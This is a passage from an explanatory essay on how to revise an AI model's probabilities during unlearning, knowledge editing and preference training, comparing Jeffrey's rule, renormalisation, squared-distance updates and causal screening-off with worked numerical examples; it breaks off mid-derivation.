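# Which conditional probabilities an AI system should keep fixed when its beliefs or dispositions are revised

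## Revising one part of a probability distribution

Most AI models assign a probability to each of their possible outputs. An image classifier assigns probabilities to a list of labels. A language model assigns them to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and, by repeating this, to whole answers. Developers sometimes want to change one of these probabilities because a fact is out of date, a law requires them to delete some training data, or the model behaves in a way they don't want. A targeted update is a change meant to alter one belief or behaviour and leave the rest alone.

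Changing the probability of one answer means changing others too, because probabilities sum to one. If a developer lowers an answer's probability from 0.90 to zero, the other answers must gain a total of 0.90. Many training methods don't control how that probability is divided. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning in language models, criticizes gradient ascent for this. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, which makes that text less likely but gives the model no guidance on what to output instead. The simplest explicit policy is to divide the freed probability among the remaining answers in proportion to their existing probabilities. Philosophers have long debated a rule for revising beliefs that uses the same arithmetic, and much of that debate bears on when this policy is a good one.

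### Conditioning and renormalisation

Given a photograph of a car, a hypothetical classifier with three labels assigns 0.90 to automobile, 0.06 to ship and 0.04 to truck. Its developer has to remove the label "automobile". In this example, that label is the removed content, meaning the content whose probability the update is meant to lower.

The standard tool is conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

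P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of ship given "not automobile" is therefore 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.60, and that of truck is 0.40. Conditioning on evidence means adopting these conditional probabilities as the new probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure as setting the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Here the factor is ten, and ship remains one and a half times as probable as truck.

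Machine-learning engineers call the same arithmetic renormalisation. They set the removed output's probability to zero and scale up the others in proportion. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) gives the formula for a classifier that has to unlearn a class. The probability of each remaining label y changes from p(y) to p(y) / (1 − p(removed)).

Whether ship should lead depends on what question the new probabilities are meant to answer. Suppose someone learns that the object in the photograph is not a car. The classifier may slightly prefer ship because there is water behind the object. In that case, 0.60 is a sensible probability for ship, given that the object isn't a car. The encyclopedia's argument for rescaling fits this situation: evidence that is true in both of two possibilities gives no reason to favour either, so their ratio should stay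 the same.

But the developer has learned nothing about the photograph, which still shows a car. The "car" label was removed for an unrelated reason. A natural question is how a classifier with no category for cars would label the photograph, and the old ratio of ship to truck does not estimate that. Most people would guess truck, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that classifiers retrained without any car pictures mostly favor truck too.

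### Jeffrey's rule and rigidity

Ordinary conditioning applies only when someone becomes certain of something, but evidence often changes a probability without making it 0 or 1. In the encyclopedia's example, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a gambler knows that the racehorse Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. When she sees a very cloudy sky, she becomes more confident, but not certain, that the course will be muddy, and so more confident that Mudrunner will win.

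Jeffrey's solution, published in 1965, starts from a partition: a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. Each member is a cell. Experience gives the cells new probabilities, and everything else follows from

P′(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) · P′(Eᵢ)

where the Eᵢ are the cells, P is the old distribution and P′ the new one. In words: for each cell, take the old probability of A given that cell, weight it by the cell's new probability, and add up. For the gambler the cells are "muddy" and "not muddy". Her probability of a win given mud stays where it was, as does her probability of a win on a dry course. Only the weights move.

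This rule assumes rigidity, which means that the update leaves probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged. Rigidity is equivalent to keeping the ratios between output probabilities fixed inside each cell. If A lies inside the cell E, the rule gives P′(A) = P(A) × P′(E) / P(E). The probability of every output in E is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio of any two. Conversely, if the ratios inside a cell don't change, each output keeps its share of the cell's probability, and that share is its conditional probability.

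*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) gives an example in which each cell contains more than one possibility. A voter thinks a certain candidate is 40% likely to win. That 40% divides 3 to 1 according to whether a second candidate, in another race, wins or loses, and the remaining 60% divides 1 to 2. After reading a newspaper column, the voter raises the first candidate's probability of winning to 8/11. This changes the ratio between the cells from 2:3 to 8:3, but rigidity keeps the ratios within each cell fixed, so the 8/11 splits into 6/11 and 2/11, and the other 3/11 into 1/11 and 2/11.

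Renormalisation is the special case in which one cell's probability becomes zero. For the classifier, one cell contains automobile and the other contains ship and truck.

| Output | Before | Automobile lowered to 0.50 | Automobile deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ship | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| truck | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The result depends on the partition, which the formula does not supply. Suppose the developer had instead grouped automobile and truck as "road vehicles", with a total probability of 0.94, and kept that total fixed while deleting automobile. Truck would get 0.94 and ship would stay at 0.06. This is also renormalisation, but within a smaller set. If every output is its own cell, Jeffrey's rule permits any redistribution, because no cell contains ratios to preserve. An instruction to keep the ratios fixed must therefore specify which ratios.

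Rigidity can also be false of the world. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) shows why this matters when a classifier's output is used in a medical decision. In its hypothetical example, a patient has chest pain, and the model gives a total probability of 0.70 to two benign causes and 0.30 to three dangerous ones. A table lists the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for each diagnosis. Jeffrey's rule combines these probabilities and risks into an overall risk of 5.57%. That figure is right if the model's probabilities are right and if, once the diagnosis is known, nothing else about the patient bears on the risk. The second condition is rigidity, and a new scan or blood test can break it. Good calibration, meaning that each diagnosis turns up as often as the model's probabilities indicate, does not guarantee rigidity.

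Humpherys and Jones also show that renormalising a partial list of diagnoses can badly distort a risk estimate. If an insurer's software receives only the two benign diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, the computed risk falls to 0.1%. If it receives only the three dangerous ones, the risk rises to about 18%. The arithmetic is correct both times, but it treats the missing diagnoses as impossible, which they are not for this patient. Humpherys and Jones propose reporting how much probability the list leaves out.

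Renormalising can't restore a cell that has been set to zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A developer who deletes "automobile" and later wants it back has to get its old probability from somewhere other than the renormalised distribution. Similarly, Rescorla (2024) points out in *Bayesian defeat of certainties* that someone who conditions on a proposition becomes certain of it, and that no later conditioning on evidence of non-zero probability can remove the certainty. His example is a scientist who conditions on an experimental result and then learns that her assistant misreported it.

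### Three kinds of targeted update

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) follows the usual convention of writing a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and editing the fact means replacing the object. For the edited question, the freed probability should therefore go to the new object. For other questions, the standard requirement is locality, which means that answers outside the scope of the edit must stay the same. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates how researchers score edits. The edited question asks which fictional universe Superman belongs to, a paraphrase tests whether the edit carries over, and a question about the record for baseball home runs tests whether unrelated knowledge survives. The last test checks only the model's top answer, so the ratios among the less likely answers could change a lot without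 affecting the score. These queries also don't cover facts that are related to the edit but aren't paraphrases of it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should keep its original meaning, which is removing the influence of particular training data. The developer names the data to be forgotten, called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Much of what people call unlearning falls outside this definition, including teaching a model to refuse and suppressing a particular output. Suppression tends to involve renormalisation that nobody states explicitly. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) analyses a common training objective that pushes down the score of a single token. If the update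 affects the other tokens evenly, their ratios stay fixed, and the runner-up rises from p to p / (1 − p(removed)). When the runner-up is a synonym, the model still expresses the same idea. If the removed word had probability 0.70 and its synonym 0.20, the synonym ends up with about 0.67. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports a related drift towards likely rephrasings in trained models.

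Preference training changes how a model tends to answer. In the classical version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers with a reward, and training raises the expected reward. It also charges a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a multiple, β, of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes the outcome as a tilt of the reference model towards high-reward answers. The exact optimum, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives, is

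π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward, π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) whatever number makes the total one. This is tilting: multiply each output's probability by a chosen weight, then rescale.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z(x) and shows that tilting multiplies their old ratio by exp((r₁ − r₂) / β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Two answers with the same reward keep their ratio, so the ideal form of preference training is a Jeffrey update in which each cell contains the answers with equal reward. In the classifier example, suppose β is 1, automobile gets a reward of about −2.2, and the other two labels get zero. The weight on automobile is then multiplied by about one ninth, and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the middle column of the table above. Harsher penalties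 bring the distribution closer to the last column, but no finite penalty reaches it. If the developer thinks truck should lead, a reward of about 1.1 for truck triples its weight, and with automobile ruled out, truck would have two thirds of the probability and ship one third.

All of this holds for the optimum. Actual training either only approximates the optimum, through a complicated procedure, or uses direct preference optimisation, which, as *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, starts from the same formula but needs no separate reward model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the ratios in a trained network match the formula.

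### Beliefs and dispositions

The classifier's 0.90 may describe either a degree of belief, meaning how confident the system is that the picture shows a car, or a disposition, meaning its tendency to act or answer in a certain way, here to output "automobile". Philosophers developed conditioning and Jeffrey's rule for degrees of belief, which they have often tied to dispositions through betting. For example, someone who is 75% confident of a claim should be willing to pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions the obvious problem that a very confident person may turn the bet down because they hate gambling.

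This problem is sharper for language models, since preference training can make an answer rare without anyone having shown it to be false. One response is to look for a model's beliefs in its internal activations rather than its output. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to estimate how far a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They also estimated conditional probabilities by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models and three subject areas, the estimates seldom obeyed the rules of probability exactly, but they generally came close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062 on a scale from zero to one. A probe's estimate is not the model's belief itself, but researchers can measure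 it before and after an update, separately from the model's outputs. The estimates and the outputs need not follow the same rule.

### Five candidates for what to hold fixed

Each of the following gives a different instruction to the developer who has to remove "automobile".

1. **The ratios.** Ship stays ahead of truck, 3 to 2, because nothing in the update favours one over the other.
2. **Whatever the cause of the change does not touch.** *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize* uses causal diagrams to separate the cases where Jeffrey's rule is rational from those where it isn't. The developer would first have to say why "automobile" is going.
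3. **The weight of the evidence.** Pettigrew and Weisberg trace this idea to Hartry Field, who in 1978 proposed that an experience should multiply the odds on a proposition by a set number, whatever the odds were beforehand. That number is the Bayes factor. A factor of one ninth takes automobile from 0.90 to 0.50, and would take a classifier that started at 0.50 down to 0.10.
4. **Nothing permanently.** Jeffrey himself denied that rigidity holds in general, according to *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022). The 3 to 2 ratio is then one more opinion, open to revision like any other.
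5. **Agreement with a retrained model.** The right probabilities for ship and truck are those of a classifier that never saw the deleted pictures, whatever the original model's ratios were.

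## The case for keeping ratios fixed

Suppose the developer removes the label "automobile", and afterwards the classifier gives truck twice the probability of ship. The odds were 3 to 2 in favor of ship before, so the odds on truck against ship have tripled. A Bayesian would make that change after seeing evidence three times as probable if the object is a truck as if it is a ship, but the developer removed the label without seeing any such evidence.

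The main argument for keeping the ratios is that when an update carries no information about how the remaining possibilities compare, changing their ratios introduces an unjustified assumption. A classifier's old ratios may be poor, but they at least come from its training data. In psychology, Luce's choice axiom makes a similar assumption about people, that removing one option doesn't change the ratios between their probabilities of choosing the others.

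The argument depends on the condition that the update carries no information about the remaining outputs. An update can carry such information without the developer intending it. Whether it does depends on what caused the update and on whether the cells screen off that cause. They do if, once we know which cell is true, learning the cause would not change the probabilities of the possibilities inside it. The mathematical results that favour fixed ratios assume the condition holds. They start from new probabilities for the cells and no other information.

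### Sufficiency

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell gave the argument a statistical form in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) by connecting rigidity with sufficiency. A summary of data is sufficient for a set of probability distributions if, once we know the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities under every distribution in the set. The number of heads in ten coin tosses is a standard example. Given seven heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, so the order doesn't help us estimate the bias. Diaconis and Zabell pointed out that an update is rigid exactly when the partition is sufficient for the set containing the old and new distributions.

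In the classifier example, suppose someone sees one label and has to guess whether it came from the original classifier or from the version with "automobile" lowered to 0.50. The label "ship" favours the new version by 5 to 1, because its probability rose from 0.06 to 0.30. So does "truck", which rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Once the guesser knows that the label isn't "automobile", learning which of the other two it is doesn't help.

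This suggests a test of whether an update was as narrow as its developer intended. One can discard every "automobile" from both classifiers' outputs on the same photograph and check whether the two sets can still be told apart. If they can, the update changed something besides the frequency of "automobile".

### The smallest change

Diaconis and Zabell also proved that Jeffrey's rule produces the distribution closest to the old one among all those that give the cells their new probabilities. This holds on several plausible measures of closeness, including KL divergence, for which the proof takes only a few lines.

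Let P be the old distribution and Q any candidate that meets the new cell probabilities. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the old and new probabilities of the cell Eᵢ. The divergence of Q from P is

D(Q ‖ P) = Σₓ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) )

Every output x lies in exactly one cell, so Q(x) equals qᵢ · Q(x | Eᵢ), and P(x) equals pᵢ · P(x | Eᵢ). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which lets us split the divergence in two:

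D(Q ‖ P) = Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + Σᵢ qᵢ · D( Q(· | Eᵢ) ‖ P(· | Eᵢ) )

The first sum compares the cells' old and new probabilities, and it is the same for every candidate because the update dictates the qᵢ. The second sum compares the old and new distributions inside each cell. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical. The total is therefore smallest when Q(x | Eᵢ) = P(x | Eᵢ) in every cell that keeps some probability. This condition is called rigidity, and only Jeffrey's rule satisfies it.

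Deleting "automobile" moves the distribution at least log(1 / 0.10), or 2.30 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), from the original. Renormalisation keeps the ratios fixed and moves it exactly that far, so it is the closest option. Giving truck two thirds of the probability and ship one third, which most people would find more sensible for a photograph of a car, adds only 0.14 nats, or about 6%. The theorem doesn't show that avoiding this extra distance matters more than giving a better answer.

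*Pseudo-Bayesian updating* gives a reason to minimise KL divergence in particular. It starts from conditions on a decision maker who learns only that one event is at least as likely as another. One condition, Conservatism, requires her to adjust her beliefs just enough to accept the news. Combined with three others, it forces her to choose the distribution with the smallest divergence, so anyone who accepts all four conditions needs no separate argument for the measure.

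Minimising KL divergence works less well when the target is a conditional probability instead of the probability of a cell. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin gives A a probability of one half, and B a probability of one half given A. She then learns that the probability of B given A should be two thirds. This seems to have no bearing on whether A is true, yet minimising the divergence lowers the probability of A to about 0.49. Any new value other than one half would also have lowered it. Judy can therefore predict, before she learns the new value, that it will either lower her confidence in A or leave it unchanged. Gaifman and Vasudevan call such a method deceptive, and argue that it is incoherent as a way of revising degrees of belief.

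Suppose a developer's only instruction is that truck should get two thirds of the probability not assigned to automobile. The minimum-divergence update raises automobile from 0.90 to 0.91, although the instruction wasn't about how probable automobile should be. The case for fixed ratios avoids this problem as long as the developer states the target as probabilities for the cells of a partition.

### Squared distance

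Which update is "closest" depends on the measure of distance, and some measures don't single out Jeffrey's rule. One is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Deleting "automobile" moves 0.90 of probability, and the total variation is 0.90 however ship and truck divide it, provided that neither loses any. Jeffrey's rule is therefore tied for closest with many other updates, including one that gives the whole 0.90 to truck.

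Minimizing the sum of the squared changes in probability also gives a single update, but it differs from the one Jeffrey's rule gives. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* that it adds the same amount to each possibility in a cell, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies each by the same factor. (Any probability that would become negative is set to zero instead.) With "automobile" removed, ship and truck each gain 0.45, so ship rises from 0.06 to 0.51 and truck from 0.04 to 0.49.

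Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue for an alternative to Jeffrey's rule on grounds of accuracy, not closeness to old beliefs. They hold that a person should choose the new beliefs that she expects, judging by her old ones, to be least inaccurate, and that squared error is the right measure of inaccuracy. In their example, someone sees a figure in the distance who is Paul, Jeff or Taj, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A further glimpse lowers the probability that the figure is a man to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, with an expected squared error of 0.780. Their alternative, which subtracts the same amount from Paul and Jeff, gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with a slightly lower expected squared error of 0.778. (Leitgeb and Pettigrew print 35/54, or about 0.65, for the second figure, but their formula gives 7/9.)

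The same calculation explains why the classifier's probabilities for "ship" and "truck" are nearly equal. By its old probabilities, the photograph is 90% likely to show a car, in which case both labels are wrong. One large mistake adds more squared error than two medium ones, so splitting the probability almost equally minimizes the expected squared error. The logarithmic measure of inaccuracy doesn't have this effect, because it depends only on the probability given to the true answer, not on how the rest is divided among the false ones.

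Leitgeb and Pettigrew apply their rule only when experience imposes new probabilities while every possibility stays open. When evidence rules a possibility out, they recommend ordinary conditioning, which gives the familiar 0.60 and 0.40. The developer sets automobile to zero, but this restricts what the classifier may output and doesn't rule out that the photograph shows a car. The example is therefore closer to the case for which Leitgeb and Pettigrew designed their rule.

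The equal-additions rule also has an advantage over renormalisation, because it can restore a deleted label. If deleting automobile has left the other two labels at 0.51 and 0.49, restoring it to 0.90 takes 0.45 from each and returns them to their original values of 0.06 and 0.04.

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, argues that the squared-distance rule is irrational. In his main example, someone is 95% sure that a car behind a door is blue and 5% sure that it is red. She also gives a probability of 0.0005 to the existence of ghosts, and considers the two questions unrelated. The door opens, and in fairly good light she becomes 99% confident that the car is red. Jeffrey's rule keeps her probability for ghosts at 0.0005. The squared-distance rule adds about 0.47 to each of two possibilities, "red and ghosts" and "red and no ghosts", which makes her about 47% confident that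 ghosts exist. If she had instead become certain that the car was red and conditioned on that, her probability for ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005.

In a second example, a voter thinks the president has a 43% chance of re-election but only a 25% chance if unemployment rises. When she becomes 98% confident that unemployment will rise, the squared-distance rule raises her confidence in re-election to 44%.

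The ghost problem is much worse in language models because they have so many possible outputs. In the earlier example, the removed word had probability 0.70 and a synonym had 0.20. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,001 tokens. The squared-distance rule adds 0.000007 to each remaining token, so the synonym stays at about 0.20, while the other 99,999 tokens rise from a combined 0.10 to about 0.80. Most of the time, the model would output a word that had been very unlikely. Renormalisation has the drawback of raising the synonym to about 0.67, but the output remains readable.

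Levinstein concludes that the problem is the use of squared error to measure inaccuracy. He shows that the logarithmic measure, under the same requirement to minimise expected inaccuracy, yields Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead suggest adding rigidity to the constraints on the new beliefs, which immediately gives Jeffrey's rule. Levinstein finds this ad hoc, and he has a point, because if accuracy is what matters, someone who expects to be more accurate by changing her ratios has no obvious reason to keep them. Leitgeb and Pettigrew say that their theory can't determine whether to require rigidity, and they think that people sometimes shouldn't require it.

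The choice of measure also affects which requirements on belief philosophers can prove. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) compares the measures in the literature and finds that some support a proof of conditioning and others support a proof that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, but none supports both. Levinstein's examples are good evidence against squared distance as a guide to updating, but they don't establish that the logarithm is the right measure for everything.

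Even so, the dispute offers little help to a developer who thinks truck should lead, because KL divergence and squared distance both leave ship ahead, if only by 0.51 to 0.49. A rule that stays as close as possible to the original probabilities should not be expected to reverse their order unless the instruction calls for it. Theories of belief revision that rank possibilities without assigning them numbers have a similar requirement. *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting* (Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues) describes a standard approach in which accepting a new claim moves the possibilities that fit it up the ranking. Those possibilities keep their order among themselves, and so do the ones that don't fit. The paper uses Jeffrey's rule to get this behaviour from probabilities.

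### Weighted accuracy and fit to data

Park (2025), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, reaches fixed ratios without choosing between squared and logarithmic error. He extends Dmitri Gallow's proposal that experience first changes how much a person values accuracy in different possibilities, and changes her probabilities only as a result. Park compares this to planning a date. Someone who comes to suspect that their partner would prefer a sports game to a concert will spend more time choosing clothes for the game, without ruling out the concert. Similarly, uncertain evidence about a partition leads a person to weight accuracy in each cell Eᵢ by some number λᵢ. She then adopts the probabilities with the highest expected weighted accuracy, calculated with her old probabilities.

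The expected weighted accuracy of a candidate c is, apart from a constant,

Σ P(w) · λᵢ · V(c, w)

where w runs over the possibilities, λᵢ is the weight of the cell containing w, and V(c, w) is how accurate c is if w is true. Now define a distribution P′ by multiplying each P(w) by its λᵢ and rescaling. The sum above is proportional to the ordinary expected accuracy of c, judged by P′. Park assumes that V is strictly proper, which means that any coherent set of probabilities expects itself to be more accurate than every alternative. The best candidate is therefore P′ itself. All the possibilities in a cell share the same λᵢ, so their ratios don't change.

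Leitgeb and Pettigrew impose the new cell probabilities from outside and keep the old way of judging accuracy, whereas Park changes how accuracy is judged and derives the new cell probabilities from that. This difference explains their disagreement better than the choice between squared and logarithmic error, since both meet Park's condition. Park's account is weakest on where the weights come from, and he admits that it may not persuade the many Bayesians who believe that experience acts directly on probabilities.

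Park's method also needs a restriction on repeated use. A weight of one ninth lowers the probability of automobile from 0.90 to 0.50, and applying the weight again would lower it to 0.10 without any new experience. Park answers that the probabilities already reflect the experience after the first step, so a second application would count that experience twice, and the person should go back to unweighted accuracy.

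Park's argument supports removal better when nobody will send the classifier car photographs any more. Accuracy on them then no longer matters, and the old ratio of ship to truck is the best available guess for the photographs that remain. If car photographs keep arriving, the developer still cares what the classifier does with them, so reducing the weight on automobile would misdescribe what the developer wants.

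Jeffrey's rule is also linked to KL divergence through fit to data. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a short proof of a theorem by Bart Jacobs. The theorem applies when hidden causes produce observations with known probabilities, and we want to estimate how common each cause is from how often each observation occurs. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probability of each cause given each observation fixed, and averages these probabilities, weighted by the observed frequencies. Under the theorem, this update never increases the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies.

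Suppose half of a population is thought to have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of people with it and 40% of people without it. The predicted rate of positives is 60%. If the observed rate is 70%, Jeffrey's rule raises the estimated share with the disease from 50% to about 54%, and the predicted rate of positives to about 62%. Repeating the update brings the predicted rate closer to 70%.

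This result differs from the one about the smallest change because it measures distance to the data, not to the old beliefs. It gives a reason to trust fixed conditional probabilities when an update responds to real frequencies, but not when a developer deletes a label for legal reasons, because then there are no new frequencies to fit.

Keeping the ratios fixed can be right for each update and still lead to false beliefs over a long series. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that some sequences of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, leave a person who follows Jeffrey's rule nearly certain of a false hypothesis. Rigidity holds at every step in his cases, and the outcome is foreseeable.

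### Training with a penalty for change

Preference training with a KL penalty applies the minimum-change idea in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilting formula for the ideal trained model as a Bayesian update. The model before training is the prior, the weight exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the ideal trained model is the posterior.

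*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a compact proof that covers an AI agent's whole sequence of steps as well as single answers. Let π be any candidate model, π_ref the model before training, and π* the ideal result. Rearranging the formula for π* shows that the reward of an answer y is β · log Z + β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)), where Z is the rescaling constant. Substituting this into the training objective makes π_ref cancel:

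E[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the result doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it applies to both human preferences and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

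Splitting the divergence as before shows why answers with equal rewards keep their ratio. If ship and truck have the same reward, every way of dividing a given total probability between them earns the same expected reward, and the penalty is smallest when the old ratio is kept.

Without a penalty, training maximises reward and does nothing to preserve anything else. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum then puts all the probability on the best answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in translation, summarisation and other tasks in which text became less fluent and less varied.

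When a rule allows no exceptions, such as a ban on a chatbot using curse words, the target distribution assigns zero probability to every string that contains a curse and scales up the probabilities of all other strings by a common factor. This is the same renormalisation, applied to whole strings instead of labels.

Korbak and colleagues say such a project can fail in two ways: the developer can define the wrong target, or training can fail to reach the right one. Fixed ratios are vulnerable to the first, because the ratio between two answers stays fixed only if their rewards are exactly equal. A reward model learns from human judgements, and in two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. If two equally good answers get scores that differ by 0.1 through chance, and β is 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities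 by e², or about 7.4. Since a reward model scores every answer, including those that nobody compared, it will usually change some ratios that the developer had no reason to change. The formula is sound, but it is false for most learned rewards that the update is uninformative about the remaining answers, as the case for fixed ratios assumes.

### Whole answers or single tokens

A language model computes the probability of a whole answer from the probabilities of its successive tokens. An update can preserve the ratios between the probabilities of whole answers or those between the probabilities of individual tokens, but preserving one set generally changes the other.

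Suppose a model's answers are two tokens long. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. A is followed by x with probability 0.9 or y with probability 0.1, and B is always followed by z. To forbid x, the developer could renormalise the probabilities of the remaining whole answers, or mask tokens during generation by setting the probability of any forbidden token to zero at each step and renormalising the rest.

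| Answer | Original | Renormalising whole answers | Masking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Ay | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Bz | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Masking keeps the ratios between the remaining tokens the same at every step. A and B stay equally likely, and y is the only token left after A. But this makes the answers Ay and Bz equally likely, when Bz used to be ten times as probable. Renormalising whole answers keeps that 10 to 1 ratio but changes the ratio of A to B from 1 to 1 into 1 to 10. Measured by KL divergence over whole answers, renormalising is the smaller change, at 0.60 nats against 1.15 for masking.

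Developers face this choice when they need output in a strict format, such as working code or a data file for another program. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding masks the tokens that cannot lead to a valid text. It would not block A in the example, because Ay is valid, and it does not account for how often the unconstrained model would break the rules after A, which is nine times out of ten. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows that the resulting texts obey the grammar, but their probabilities are no longer proportional to the ones the model originally gave them, and quality can suffer.

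If whole answers are what matters, the correct weight for a first token is its probability multiplied by the chance that the model will finish acceptably after it. That is 0.5 × 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 1 for B, which restores the 1 to 10 ratio. The chance of an acceptable ending is hard to know in advance. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* proposes an algorithm that improves its estimates with each sample. A simpler method, which Korbak and colleagues mention, is to let the model write freely, discard any unacceptable answer and try again. This gives exactly the renormalised distribution over whole answers. On average, it needs fewer than two attempts in the example, but a thousand if only one answer in a thousand is acceptable.

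Renormalising whole answers isn't always the right choice. Suppose a model starts half its answers with A and half with B. Those starting with A are about a medical subject and usually contain something forbidden, while those starting with B are about something else. Renormalising whole answers cuts the share of medical answers from 50% to 9%. A developer who wants the model to keep discussing medicine without the forbidden content would do better to treat "starts with A" and "starts with B" as cells, hold each at 0.5, and renormalise inside them. In this example, that is the same as masking. Both methods keep ratios fixed, but they use different partitions. The developer has to decide whether to preserve the balance between subjects before minimising KL divergence can determine which method to use.

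## The case for asking what caused the revision

Suppose a journalist has written that a certain woman is the mayor of a town (R) and that the town hall dates from 1911 (C). A language model learned both claims from the journalist's articles and from nowhere else. The journalist is reliable with probability 0.8. Each claim is true with probability 0.9 if the journalist is reliable and 0.3 if not, and the two claims are independent given whether the journalist is reliable. The initial probability of each claim is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

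The developer then finds out that the journalist is unreliable and lowers R to 0.30. C depends on the same journalist, so it should fall to 0.30 too.

Jeffrey's rule on the partition {R, not R} gives a different answer. Both claims are true with probability 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.666. Dividing by 0.78, the original probability of R, gives a probability of 0.85 for C given R, and a similar calculation gives 0.52 for C given not R. Keeping these two numbers fixed and lowering R to 0.30 puts C at 0.62, more than twice what it should be. No other new value for R would fix this, because the rule takes a weighted average of 0.85 and 0.52 and so can't bring C below 0.52. An edit that changes only R leaves C at 0.78, which is even further from the correct value.

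Yet each of these figures for C would be correct if something else had lowered R.

| What lowers R | New value of R | Correct value of C |
|---|---|---|
| The journalist proves unreliable | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Town records show that the woman was never mayor | 0 | 0.52 |
| A resident who is sometimes wrong denies R | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| A new mayor took office this morning | 0 | 0.78 |

When the records show that R is false, ordinary conditioning is right. One false claim lowers the probability that the journalist is reliable from 0.80 to 0.36, but she may still be reliable, because reliable journalists make mistakes too. Proving R false lowers the probability of C less than exposing the journalist as unreliable does, even though exposing her leaves R with some chance of being true.

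The resident has no connection with the journalist, and we can suppose that she denies R about eight times as often when it is false as when it is true. This is the case that suits Jeffrey's rule. The new mayor's arrival has no bearing on whether the journalist was right when she wrote, so C stays where it was. (If the news had included the fact that the woman was mayor until this morning, C would have risen to 0.85.)

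On this view, a developer may keep the ratios only if whatever prompted the change bears on other matters solely through the revised partition.

### Screening off

That condition is the screening-off condition, and Jeffrey's rule follows from it in a few lines, which Pettigrew and Weisberg set out in a footnote. Let D be whatever prompted the revision, E the claim whose probability changes, and H any other claim. The partition {E, not E} screens off D from H if

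P(H | E and D) = P(H | E)

P(H | not E and D) = P(H | not E)

Someone who could put D into words, and who already had the relevant probabilities, would simply condition on it. By the law of total probability, her new probability for H would be

P(H | D) = P(H | E and D) · P(E | D) + P(H | not E and D) · P(not E | D)

Screening off allows us to drop D from the first factor in each term:

P(H | D) = P(H | E) · P(E | D) + P(H | not E) · P(not E | D)

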